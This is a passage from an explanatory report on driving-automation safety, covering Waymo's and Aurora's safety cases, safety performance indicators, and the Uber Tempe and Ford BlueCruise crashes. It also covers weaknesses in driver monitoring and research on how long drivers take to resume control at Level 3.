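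The paper also omits the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should agree on which measures to use before they agree on minimum values. That is a good reason not to impose Waymo's targets on other companies, but it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't publish them.

The public can read Waymo's method, its criteria and many of its research papers, but not the safety case. Favarò and colleagues describe the 2023 publication as "a methods paper, not a results paper". Waymo has also gone to court to withhold related material. The Next Web (2022) reported that someone had requested documents Waymo had submitted to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Waymo won the right to withhold parts that it said contained trade secrets, including its collision analyses and details of how its cars hand control to safety drivers.

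Most of the known reviewers work for Waymo. Safety experts who didn't develop the methods write the case, the people who run the methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD also audited the safety case programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read its policies, interviewed employees, and confirmed that the programme follows an industry guide and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has an orderly process for writing and maintaining its case, but it doesn't show that the claims in the case are true.

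### How Aurora argues

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, works in the opposite direction. Its framework starts with the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divides this into five:

- The vehicle drives proficiently when everything is working.
- It remains acceptably safe when parts fail.
- The company evaluates and resolves the safety problems it identifies.
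- The vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

Aurora's engineers then select the claims that apply to each use. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* explains that the case for trucks with a vehicle operator on board includes claims about the operator's hiring, training and ability to control the truck. The driverless case replaces those claims with others showing that the truck can operate without one. When Aurora published the report, it was about to complete the driverless case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston.

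The claim about the company's trustworthiness belongs in an engineering document because a company's conduct affects the safety of its cars, as the field had learned from experience. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) notes that Aurora's Nat Beuse had helped establish a new approach to safety at Uber's automated-vehicle unit after one of its cars killed the pedestrian in Tempe. Aurora later bought that unit.

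Aurora has published the top four levels of its framework, so outsiders can see which subjects it considers relevant, but not the complete argument for the Dallas–Houston route or the evidence behind it. The 2025 report gives much more detail about the trucks, but it is a voluntary self-assessment of the kind NHTSA encourages developers to publish. Aurora also has a Safety Advisory Board, though advising a company is a weaker check than assessing its case with the power to reject it.

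Waymo builds its safety case from its existing methods, so the case is likely to match what employees do, but a hazard that none of the methods covers could go unnoticed. Waymo's reviewers look for such gaps when they consider the criteria as a set. In Aurora's approach, a gap should show up as a claim with nothing to support it, but staff may be tempted to fill it with the closest evidence they have.

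### Keeping the case true after release

An argument that was sound when written can become false as the city changes its crossings, tyres wear, and developers update the software. Safety performance indicators are meant to show when this has happened. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) requires an indicator to have a measurement, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that the measurement can contradict. Smoothness in corners matters to passengers, but it is not usually a safety performance indicator because it does not usually test a claim in the safety case. A count of missed pedestrians also needs a threshold before it can be an indicator.

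In the crossing example, the indicator could be how many times a month a pedestrian has to stop, hurry or step back because of one of the cars. Suppose the fleet meets 200,000 pedestrians a month at unsignalled crossings. At the limit of one failure in 100,000, the fleet would average two failures a month, though some months would have more by chance. If the developer sets the threshold at six a month, a fleet exactly at the limit would reach it in about 1.7% of months, or roughly once in five years.

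If an update tripled the failure rate, the fleet would have a 55% chance of reaching the threshold within one month and a 91% chance within three months. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. The developer should also investigate any serious collision at once, whatever the monthly count.

Reaching the threshold should start a search for the cause. Loba and colleagues distinguish between two outcomes. The engineers may find that the assumptions behind the indicator were poor, for example because reviewers had counted joggers who were hurrying anyway, and correct the measurement or the threshold. Or they may find that the car has a real problem, and then they have to change the car or its domain and revise the argument. During the search, the developer can slow the cars near crossings or suspend part of the service. Because raising the threshold would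 stop the alarm even if the problem remained, someone outside the team responsible for the software should have to approve any increase.

The harder problem is that a car can't count the pedestrians it never detected. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests indirect measures for a prototype approaching a pedestrian crossing, such as how uncertain the recognition network is, and conditions known to affect it, including weather, time of day and speed. These can give early warning, but a network can be confident and wrong, so the developer would still need people to watch a random sample of recordings from crossings and look for pedestrians the software missed.

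### Bias, paperwork and false precision

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, has made the best-known criticism of safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence favourably. This tendency is stronger when their employer has already announced a launch date. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also objects to drawing the argument as a tree, as is often done, because separate branches encourage people to consider each claim in isolation. The crossing example had this fault, since the evidence for each sensor looked fine on its own but rain affected both sensors.

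Waymo's columns for limitations and rejected alternatives are a direct response to Leveson, as Favarò and colleagues say. The columns should help, but the objections still come from inside the company, and an employee can record a minor objection and answer it well while leaving out a serious one.

The Nimrod inquiry showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the case had failed to deal with the fire hazard and left many others unresolved. People involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the case as a formality.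 Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

A driverless-car company with hundreds of millions of good miles could easily make the same assumption. The miles show that the fleet has been safe on average but, like the Nimrod's years of service, they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a rare combination of conditions that has not yet occurred.

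A third problem is false precision. The developer in the crossing example could have written "one in a million" in its safety case, and that would have looked more rigorous than admitting that nobody had measured the joint miss rate. Yet one mistaken assumption about 1% of encounters changed the answer by a factor of 25. A claim without numbers cannot be tested, so it is better to give the figure with the assumptions that affect it most, and to show how much it changes under different ones.

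### Outside assessment and positive trust balance

The usual remedy for bias is an independent assessor. The Nimrod safety case had one, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved BAE Systems' work without reading the reports. Besides formal independence, assessors need access to the evidence as well as the policies, and enough time to read it. They should choose which claims to examine closely, and be able to withhold approval without losing the next contract. An assessor who picked the detection claim at random and asked for the double misses would have found the problem with the crossing case in an afternoon.

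Koopman and Wagner start from a different difficulty, which is that no assessor can verify a new car's fatality rate before launch. Even 10 million test miles without a serious incident would, by their estimate, be a hundred times too few. The public therefore has to trust the developer to manage the uncertainty that remains. They call their standard for earning this trust a "positive trust balance", and it has four requirements:

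- The car is as safe as simulation and testing can show.
- The engineers have followed rigorous standards that go beyond testing.
- The company collects data from the road and uses it to reduce risk throughout each vehicle's life.
- The company is open about safety, including whether it follows good practice and whether its corrections work.

Positive trust balance supplements positive risk balance, which compares the harm driverless cars cause with the harm human drivers cause. Risk balance is the better measure once the cars have driven enough miles to calculate it. Until then, the crash rate is unknown, and trust balance gives regulators something else to examine.

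A company could meet all four requirements and still have an unsafe car. Koopman and Wagner accept this, writing that at deployment people will know only whether the car is "apparently safe". Their requirements also have no pass mark. When they made the proposal, both ran a company that specialised in the safety of automated systems, and Koopman had helped to write UL 4600, so they had an interest in developers doing more of this work. Still, outsiders can test some of what they ask for. A developer that published its indicators and thresholds before launch, then reported every time it crossed a threshold, would give people a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its reputation.

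### Do safety cases make anything safer?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Researchers can't easily run an experiment in which some developers write safety cases and others don't, and there are too few driverless fleets to compare statistically. The effect is hard to isolate in other industries too. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator around the same time, so a later fall in accidents could not be credited to safety cases alone.

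Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show that writing a safety case makes cars safer either, because the rate could be due entirely to the company's established methods. Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars when it began to write a formal case, and Favarò and colleagues present the case as an extension of those methods. They also acknowledge that the quality of the argument doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of the automated driving system.

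There is better support for a narrower benefit, that writing out an argument carefully exposes its gaps. Loba and colleagues found a missing claim in a very small example, and Haddon-Cave identified a fatal hazard that a competent safety case should have revealed. Developers could test for this benefit by recording each design change, restriction or delayed launch that resulted from work on the safety case. If a company had written hundreds of pages and could not name one such result, an assessor would have good reason to suspect that it wrote the case to justify a decision already made.

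## Why do people who supervise automation stop watching?

A safety case for a car with a person at the wheel usually includes the claim that the person will notice the system's mistakes and correct them. Level 2 drivers and safety drivers both have this job. They often have to do it without warning, because software that has failed to detect a stopped car cannot alert them to it.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in people who monitored automated industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. A company installs a controller that does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the controller is working.

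### Attention and trust

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step around a blank clock face and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for much longer than half an hour when very little changes.

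Drivers on real roads show a similar weakness. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system, cites several studies in which drivers handled phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, with Level 2 automation on than when driving manually.

But fatigue during a single trip can't be the whole explanation. The safety driver in Tempe had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes when the car hit a pedestrian. The two BlueCruise crashes happened in the 26th and 16th minutes after the drivers started their cars. These drivers seem more likely to have learned on earlier trips that they could look away and nothing would happen.

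Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that people should trust a system as much as its capability justifies. Otherwise they will either rely on it for things it can't do or not use it when it would help. Trust also has to vary with the situation. A driver might reasonably trust a car to stay in its lane but not to brake for a stopped vehicle at night.

Thousands of uneventful miles can't show a driver that it is safe to stop watching, though they feel like strong evidence. One of the Fords in the BlueCruise crashes had 11,970 miles on its odometer. Suppose its owner had used BlueCruise for all of those miles without seeing a dangerous error. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths, the owner could be 95% confident only that such errors happened less than once in about 4,000 miles. By comparison, human-driven cars are in a police-reported crash about once every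 300,000 miles.

### Why a better system gives its supervisor less practice

A driver who rarely has to correct the system also gets little practice at recognising its errors. Here is an invented example of a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year with the automation on:

| Miles between dangerous errors | Errors per year | Share the driver catches | Miles between crashes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 12 | 99% | 100,000 |
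| 10,000 | 1.2 | 85% | about 67,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 50% | 2,000,000 |

The system in the second row is ten times as reliable as the one in the first, but the car crashes 50% more often because the driver now misses 15% of the errors instead of 1%. In the third row, the driver would encounter an error about once in 83 years and be little help when it happened, but this matters much less because the system fails so rarely. The second system is the most dangerous in this example because it is reliable enough that people stop watching, but still needs them to watch.

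The catch rates are guesses, and nobody has measured how steeply attention falls as systems improve. Still, Bainbridge drew a similar lesson from industry, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Drivers of Level 2 cars usually get no training beyond the owner's manual.

She also warned that operators lose manual skills they don't use. This is probably a smaller problem for Level 2 drivers, who still drive manually much of the time. They are more likely to lose awareness of the traffic around them. A driver who looks up from a screen may know how to swerve but not whether there is a car in the next lane.

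### Misunderstanding what the car is doing

Even an attentive driver can be wrong about which tasks the car is handling. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a mode that requires hands on the wheel, shown by different icons on the instrument panel. It can switch between them during a drive, and the driver can also use adaptive cruise control alone.

Ford knew about this risk before it launched the system. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019 showed that some drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings. Jacobs gives some of the figures in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. When Ford tested General Motors' rival system, 80% of participants missed critical cues that it had disengaged,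 and a quarter assumed that the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. In Ford's 2019 studies, more than half pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the system would correct the car if it drifted out of its lane.

Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts, and that neither customer feedback nor its own research has shown confusion since the launch. However, a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), which NTSB cites, found that between 12% and 52% of owners of Level 2 cars, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. These owners had similar legal duties but very different ideas of what their cars could do, so the cars' design or marketing probably influenced them.

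### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo belonging to Uber's automated-driving unit was travelling along a lit street in Tempe, Arizona, according to the NTSB. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The automated driving system was in control, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel.

The timeline below combines accounts of the NTSB's findings in Bus & Motorcoach News, Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

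| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but does not identify her as a pedestrian. |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Its label for her keeps changing. Each change resets the tracking, so the software fails to predict that she will cross the car's path. |
| 1.5 | It plans to steer around her as though she were a stationary object. |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard. |
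| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and tells the safety driver that the car is slowing down. |
| Almost 0 | The safety driver takes the wheel. |

The software had not been programmed to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency manoeuvres, which behaved erratically, so it did not brake hard. They had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever the computer was driving, because, according to Uber, the two systems were not compatible (Streetsblog USA). That left the safety driver as the only protection against a serious error.

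She was looking down towards her phone and, according to Fortune (2019), watching a video on it. She looked up about a second before the impact. At 40 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 50 metres to stop. Such a driver could have avoided the collision by noticing Herzberg at least about 2.8 seconds before the impact.

Hard braking by the computer would also have helped. If the brakes had taken full effect 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 10 mph. With a 0.2-second delay, it would have hit her at nearly 20 mph, but it actually hit her at nearly 40 mph. These calculations are rough, but they show how much protection Uber gave up by relying on its safety driver for emergency braking.

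NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also cites Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against overreliance on automation, all of which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's automated-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no separate safety division. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Managers could have reviewed recordings of the safety drivers but rarely did.

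A manager who watched a few hours of that footage each week could have noticed a driver's habit of looking at a phone before it led to a death. A second person in the car might have discouraged the habit, though both people could get bored and stop watching. The safety driver was at fault, but replacing her with someone else would have left most of the risk in place.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments (NHTSA, 2020).

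### The BlueCruise crashes

The two Ford drivers were customers rather than employees, and each car had a camera meant to make sure the driver watched the road. In both crashes, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

The first crash happened on 24 February 2024 on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane. The driver ahead of the Ford, whose car had no cruise control, changed lanes just in time. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing the Honda's driver.

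Eight days later, on 3 March, a driver in Philadelphia stopped in the left lane of a motorway to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. The driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around them, lost control and hit a barrier. The Ford then hit the stopped cars at 72.4 mph, killing both of their drivers. The crash was in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and an impact at 72.4 mph carries more than two and a half times the energy of one at 45 mph.

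Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford designed it this way because its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly on a motorway is dangerous. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. In the Philadelphia crash, the combined radar and camera data showed a stationary object only 0.4 seconds before impact, and its confidence score was zero, when braking required a score of five.

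So the driver was the only dependable safeguard in this situation, and Ford's owner's manual did not explain that. It warned that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night, but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

#### What the driver-monitoring camera missed

Ford's camera tracked where the driver was looking and triggered an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance back and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert.

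The San Antonio driver came close to doing this. While following directions to a charging station, he looked at the car's central screen three times in the last five seconds, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between those glances he looked at the road for a total of one second, according to the itemised list in the NTSB report, though another passage puts it at no more than 0.4 seconds. The system classed him as attentive. He may well have believed what he later told Ford, that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

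In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a matching car and asked him to look at a phone. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the road, because its camera couldn't detect that the phone was in the way.

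Warnings did not keep either driver's attention. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, looked up briefly each time, and went back to the screen. The Philadelphia driver received an alert 26 seconds before its crash.

#### Findings, recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. In Philadelphia, alcohol also impaired the driver, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. The NTSB criticised Ford for allowing drivers to switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and for not requiring them to use the car's speed-limiting feature. Even with that feature on, drivers could set a speed 20 mph above the limit.

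The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitoring system count repeated short glances, tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also wants tighter limits on speeding and emergency braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It asked NHTSA to require better monitoring and data recording in all new Level 2 cars, and the Department of Transportation to write design guidelines. "We cannot take a ‘hands off’ approach to hands-free driving technology," said the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (NTSB (2026)). The NTSB can only recommend these changes.

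Ford spokesperson Amy Mast told ArcaMax that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents". Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

Her first point is compatible with the NTSB's criticisms, since a monitoring system can work exactly as designed and still be badly designed. Her second point is misleading about San Antonio, where the NTSB ruled out that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The Honda driver did have alcohol in his blood, and his impairment may explain why he had stopped in the lane, but not why the Ford driver failed to notice him.

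### Can monitoring keep drivers attentive?

Older Level 2 systems inferred attention from small movements of the steering wheel. This is weak evidence, because a driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message. The systems also allowed very long gaps between detected touches. In a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car's Autopilot system was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

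A camera is better because it measures where the driver is looking, but its usefulness depends on the rules for interpreting the measurements. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, sets stricter requirements for top-rated cars than those that the crashed Fords met:

| | Crashed Fords | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in any 30 |
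| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for an estimated 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that met the European standard would probably have warned him about his repeated glances. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, but the United States does not require them.

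An earlier alert does little good if the driver looks up and then goes back to the phone. Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied drivers on ordinary trips with a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. The NTSB reports that these drivers got an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, about once every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers can easily learn to treat a warning that frequent as a routine prompt to touch the wheel.

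Even drivers who watch the road may fail to intervene in time. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it, a mistake that a gaze-tracking camera could not have detected.

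A lockout penalizes a driver who ignores warnings by disabling the automation for a time. IIHS includes lockouts in its rating criteria for Level 2 systems, and in its first round of ratings, in 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor. There is much less evidence on whether lockouts reduce crashes. They should work best against deliberate misuse, because a driver who wants to keep using the system has a reason to watch. They won't do much for a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is wandering, and a locked-out driver might keep using a phone while steering by hand.

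Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the system, although the car kept less exactly to the centre of its lane. Conversely, Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that users of newer systems, which steered for longer without interruption, did considerably more besides driving than users of the same maker's earlier system. A slightly worse lane-keeping system may therefore be safer as long as a person has to supervise it. But shared steering requires hands on the wheel, so it can't help with the hands-free systems that carmakers most want to sell.

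Carmakers can also reduce the harm when drivers stop watching. Ford already restricts hands-free driving to motorways it has mapped, and the NTSB praised this because it doesn't rely on drivers to follow an instruction. A speed cap wouldn't rely on them either. If Ford had capped BlueCruise at 65 mph, its cruise control might at least have started to brake for a stationary vehicle.

Employers of safety drivers have more options than carmakers do. They can limit shifts, rotate routes, watch recordings and dismiss people who use phones. They could also copy airport security, where software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners keep finding something. A company could stage surprise failures on a test track or in a simulator, but should not do so on a public road.

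### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla sells the best-known Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The NTSB found that inattention caused by overreliance was part of the probable cause of every Level 2 crash it investigated before the Ford ones, including several Tesla crashes. The driver in a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone.

In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to check drivers' attention than monitoring steering-wheel movement. Robert Sumwalt, then its chairman, said in 2020 that five had responded and Tesla had ignored the request. Tesla has since started monitoring drivers with a cabin camera.

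NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about design when it closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and found that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact, about as much time as the safety driver in Tempe had.

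During that investigation, Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles in December 2023 (CBT News) to add safeguards, including more prominent alerts and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation. It maintains that drivers are responsible at all times and that its cars go several times further between crashes with the automation on than the average US car.

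Tesla's comparison is weak because it sets newer cars, often on motorways, against all cars on all roads. It also credits the automation when the driver prevents a crash. That is fair if the claim is about the driver and the car together, but it is little evidence of how safe the car would be if the driver stopped watching. NHTSA is still investigating Full Self-Driving.

Tesla is much better than other carmakers at reporting crashes, Homendy says in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026), so its long list of reported crashes doesn't show that its system is worse than others. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from its customer's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

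### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Ford makes a claim similar to Tesla's, telling The Wall Street Journal that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention" and that people have travelled more than half a billion miles with it. Since 2021 Ford has reported 32 crashes in which its automation may have been on, three of them fatal. Three fatal crashes in 500 million miles is 0.6 per 100 million, about half the national rate of 1.25 deaths. But with so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.8. Motorways are also safer than other roads, and Ford may not know about every crash.

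In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different levels of driver assistance. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking does have clear benefits, and Homendy drew the same distinction in March 2026 when she called hands-free systems convenience features.

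These results could hide a small benefit from partial automation, or a small increase in crashes like the 11% that Goodall estimated for one feature. Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, where crashes are already rare, and the records don't usually show whether it was on. Researchers could settle much of this by comparing the same models on the same roads with the automation on and off, but they would need every carmaker to record when its system was in use. The NTSB first asked for such records in 2017. NHTSA planned to consider a rule that would have covered them, but dropped the plan in 2025.

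## Can a driver take back control in time when the car asks?

A Level 3 car does not rely on its driver to watch the road, so it avoids the main weakness of Level 2, where the driver has to keep watching and their attention fades. But a Level 3 driver must still be able to start driving again after a long time doing something else. Safety therefore depends on how quickly drivers can take back control, how much warning the car can give, and what the car does if nobody responds.

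### From the request to stable control

Suppose a driver is reading on a motorway when the car detects that the lane markings end ahead. This is a limit of its operational design domain, so it sounds a takeover request. The driver looks up, puts the book down and takes the wheel. In simulator tests by Gold and Bengler (2014), drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 to 0.9 seconds on average and touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds.

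The driver takes longer to understand the situation again, including where the lane goes, how fast the traffic ahead is moving, whether anyone is alongside and why the car issued the request. The driver then makes a first deliberate input, which researchers commonly define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Takeover time is the time from the request to that input, while the time budget is the time from the request until the system stops driving or the car reaches the hazard.

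A driver can make a first input well before regaining good control, because that input takes only one decision. A driver who brakes hard at the sound of the alarm has a short takeover time, even without knowing what is behind the car. Steady driving requires continuous small corrections, each based on an up-to-date picture of the road.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) found that the speed and quality of a takeover have partly different causes. They analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers, who had 7 seconds for each one. Traffic and the difficulty of the drivers' memory tasks varied. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far the driver's ability exceeded the demands of the situation.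 A carmaker that measures only response times could therefore overlook takeovers that are fast but poor.

### How long do drivers take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites these figures.

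The numbers match, but Liang and colleagues describe the data as 520 takeover cases. Zhang and colleagues averaged 520 group results, each the mean or median for a set of drivers in one experimental condition. Individual drivers must vary more than these group results do. The average also gives a group of 20 people the same weight as a group of over 100.

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is probably shorter than a real Level 3 driver would take. About 12% of the results come from Level 2 experiments, and the average without them is 2.80 seconds. People who never responded had no takeover time to record, so the reported means leave them out. Most of the studies also tested the same people more than once, and drivers responded about a second faster the second time, but someone who owns a Level 3 car might go weeks between requests.

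The top of the range, a mean of 19.79 seconds, is misleading in the other direction because it comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, a study of 26 drivers in non-urgent handovers, also found much longer times than earlier research had reported. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the difference at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver had been doing.

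Designers can influence some of the causes of this variation. In experiments that compared drivers who were holding a device with drivers who were not, holding one added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included sound or vibration than when it was only visual, although few studies tested this. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers were more cautious and chose to respond promptly.

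Takeover times also differ between simulators and real roads. Liang and colleagues contrast the 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds, which they calculated from 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected from four manufacturers. The real-road average is less than half as long, but it comes from test programmes, in which safety drivers are supposed to be watching the road already, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a customer who is reading would respond. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in real cars, so there is still little direct evidence on how quickly Level 3 owners respond.

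### What happens after the first input

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, compared giving drivers 5 and 7 seconds to take back control in a BMW simulator. The participants, all BMW employees, rode along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the automation was flawless and would alert them if it needed help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. Drivers could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane.

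The analysis covered 28 of these drivers, along with 13 others who had driven the same road manually and received no warning sound.

| Average result | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

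Peak acceleration here includes braking and swerving, so a high value means the driver braked or swerved violently. Drivers returning from automation reached about twice the peak acceleration of manual drivers, even though they had 7 seconds' warning and the manual drivers had only 5.

Drivers used part of the extra time to decide and part to manoeuvre. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but on a busier road some of the drivers who didn't look could have hit a car in their blind spot. The groups were small, and the difference in acceleration between the two time budgets could be due to chance, but the difference between automated and manual driving was statistically significant.

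In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long drivers took to settle down once they were back in control. They reported results for 37 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Each time, the driver had to steer and control the speed for at least a minute.

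Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds, then a burst of them. Their steering and lane position settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because they were looking away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Their gaze was steadier when the automation switched off at regular intervals.

Those 40 seconds started when the automation had already stopped driving, whereas a takeover time starts while it is still in control, so they can't be compared directly with a 10-second time budget. During them, the driver is fully in charge but not yet driving steadily, and a car at 70 mph covers about 1.25 km. A driver who steers unsteadily can still be in control, and most would get through this period without harm on an empty road. The unsteadiness matters most when the car hands over because something difficult lies ahead.

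### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres every second, so it covers 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and 361 metres in 10 seconds. If the driver then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 93 metres to stop.

A designer who set the time budget at the mean of 2.72 seconds would leave a large share of drivers with no time at all. How large depends on the distribution, which is right-skewed: most drivers respond fairly quickly, and a long tail of drivers take much longer. A log-normal curve has this shape. If takeover times follow one, the share of drivers who have made no deliberate input after *t* seconds is

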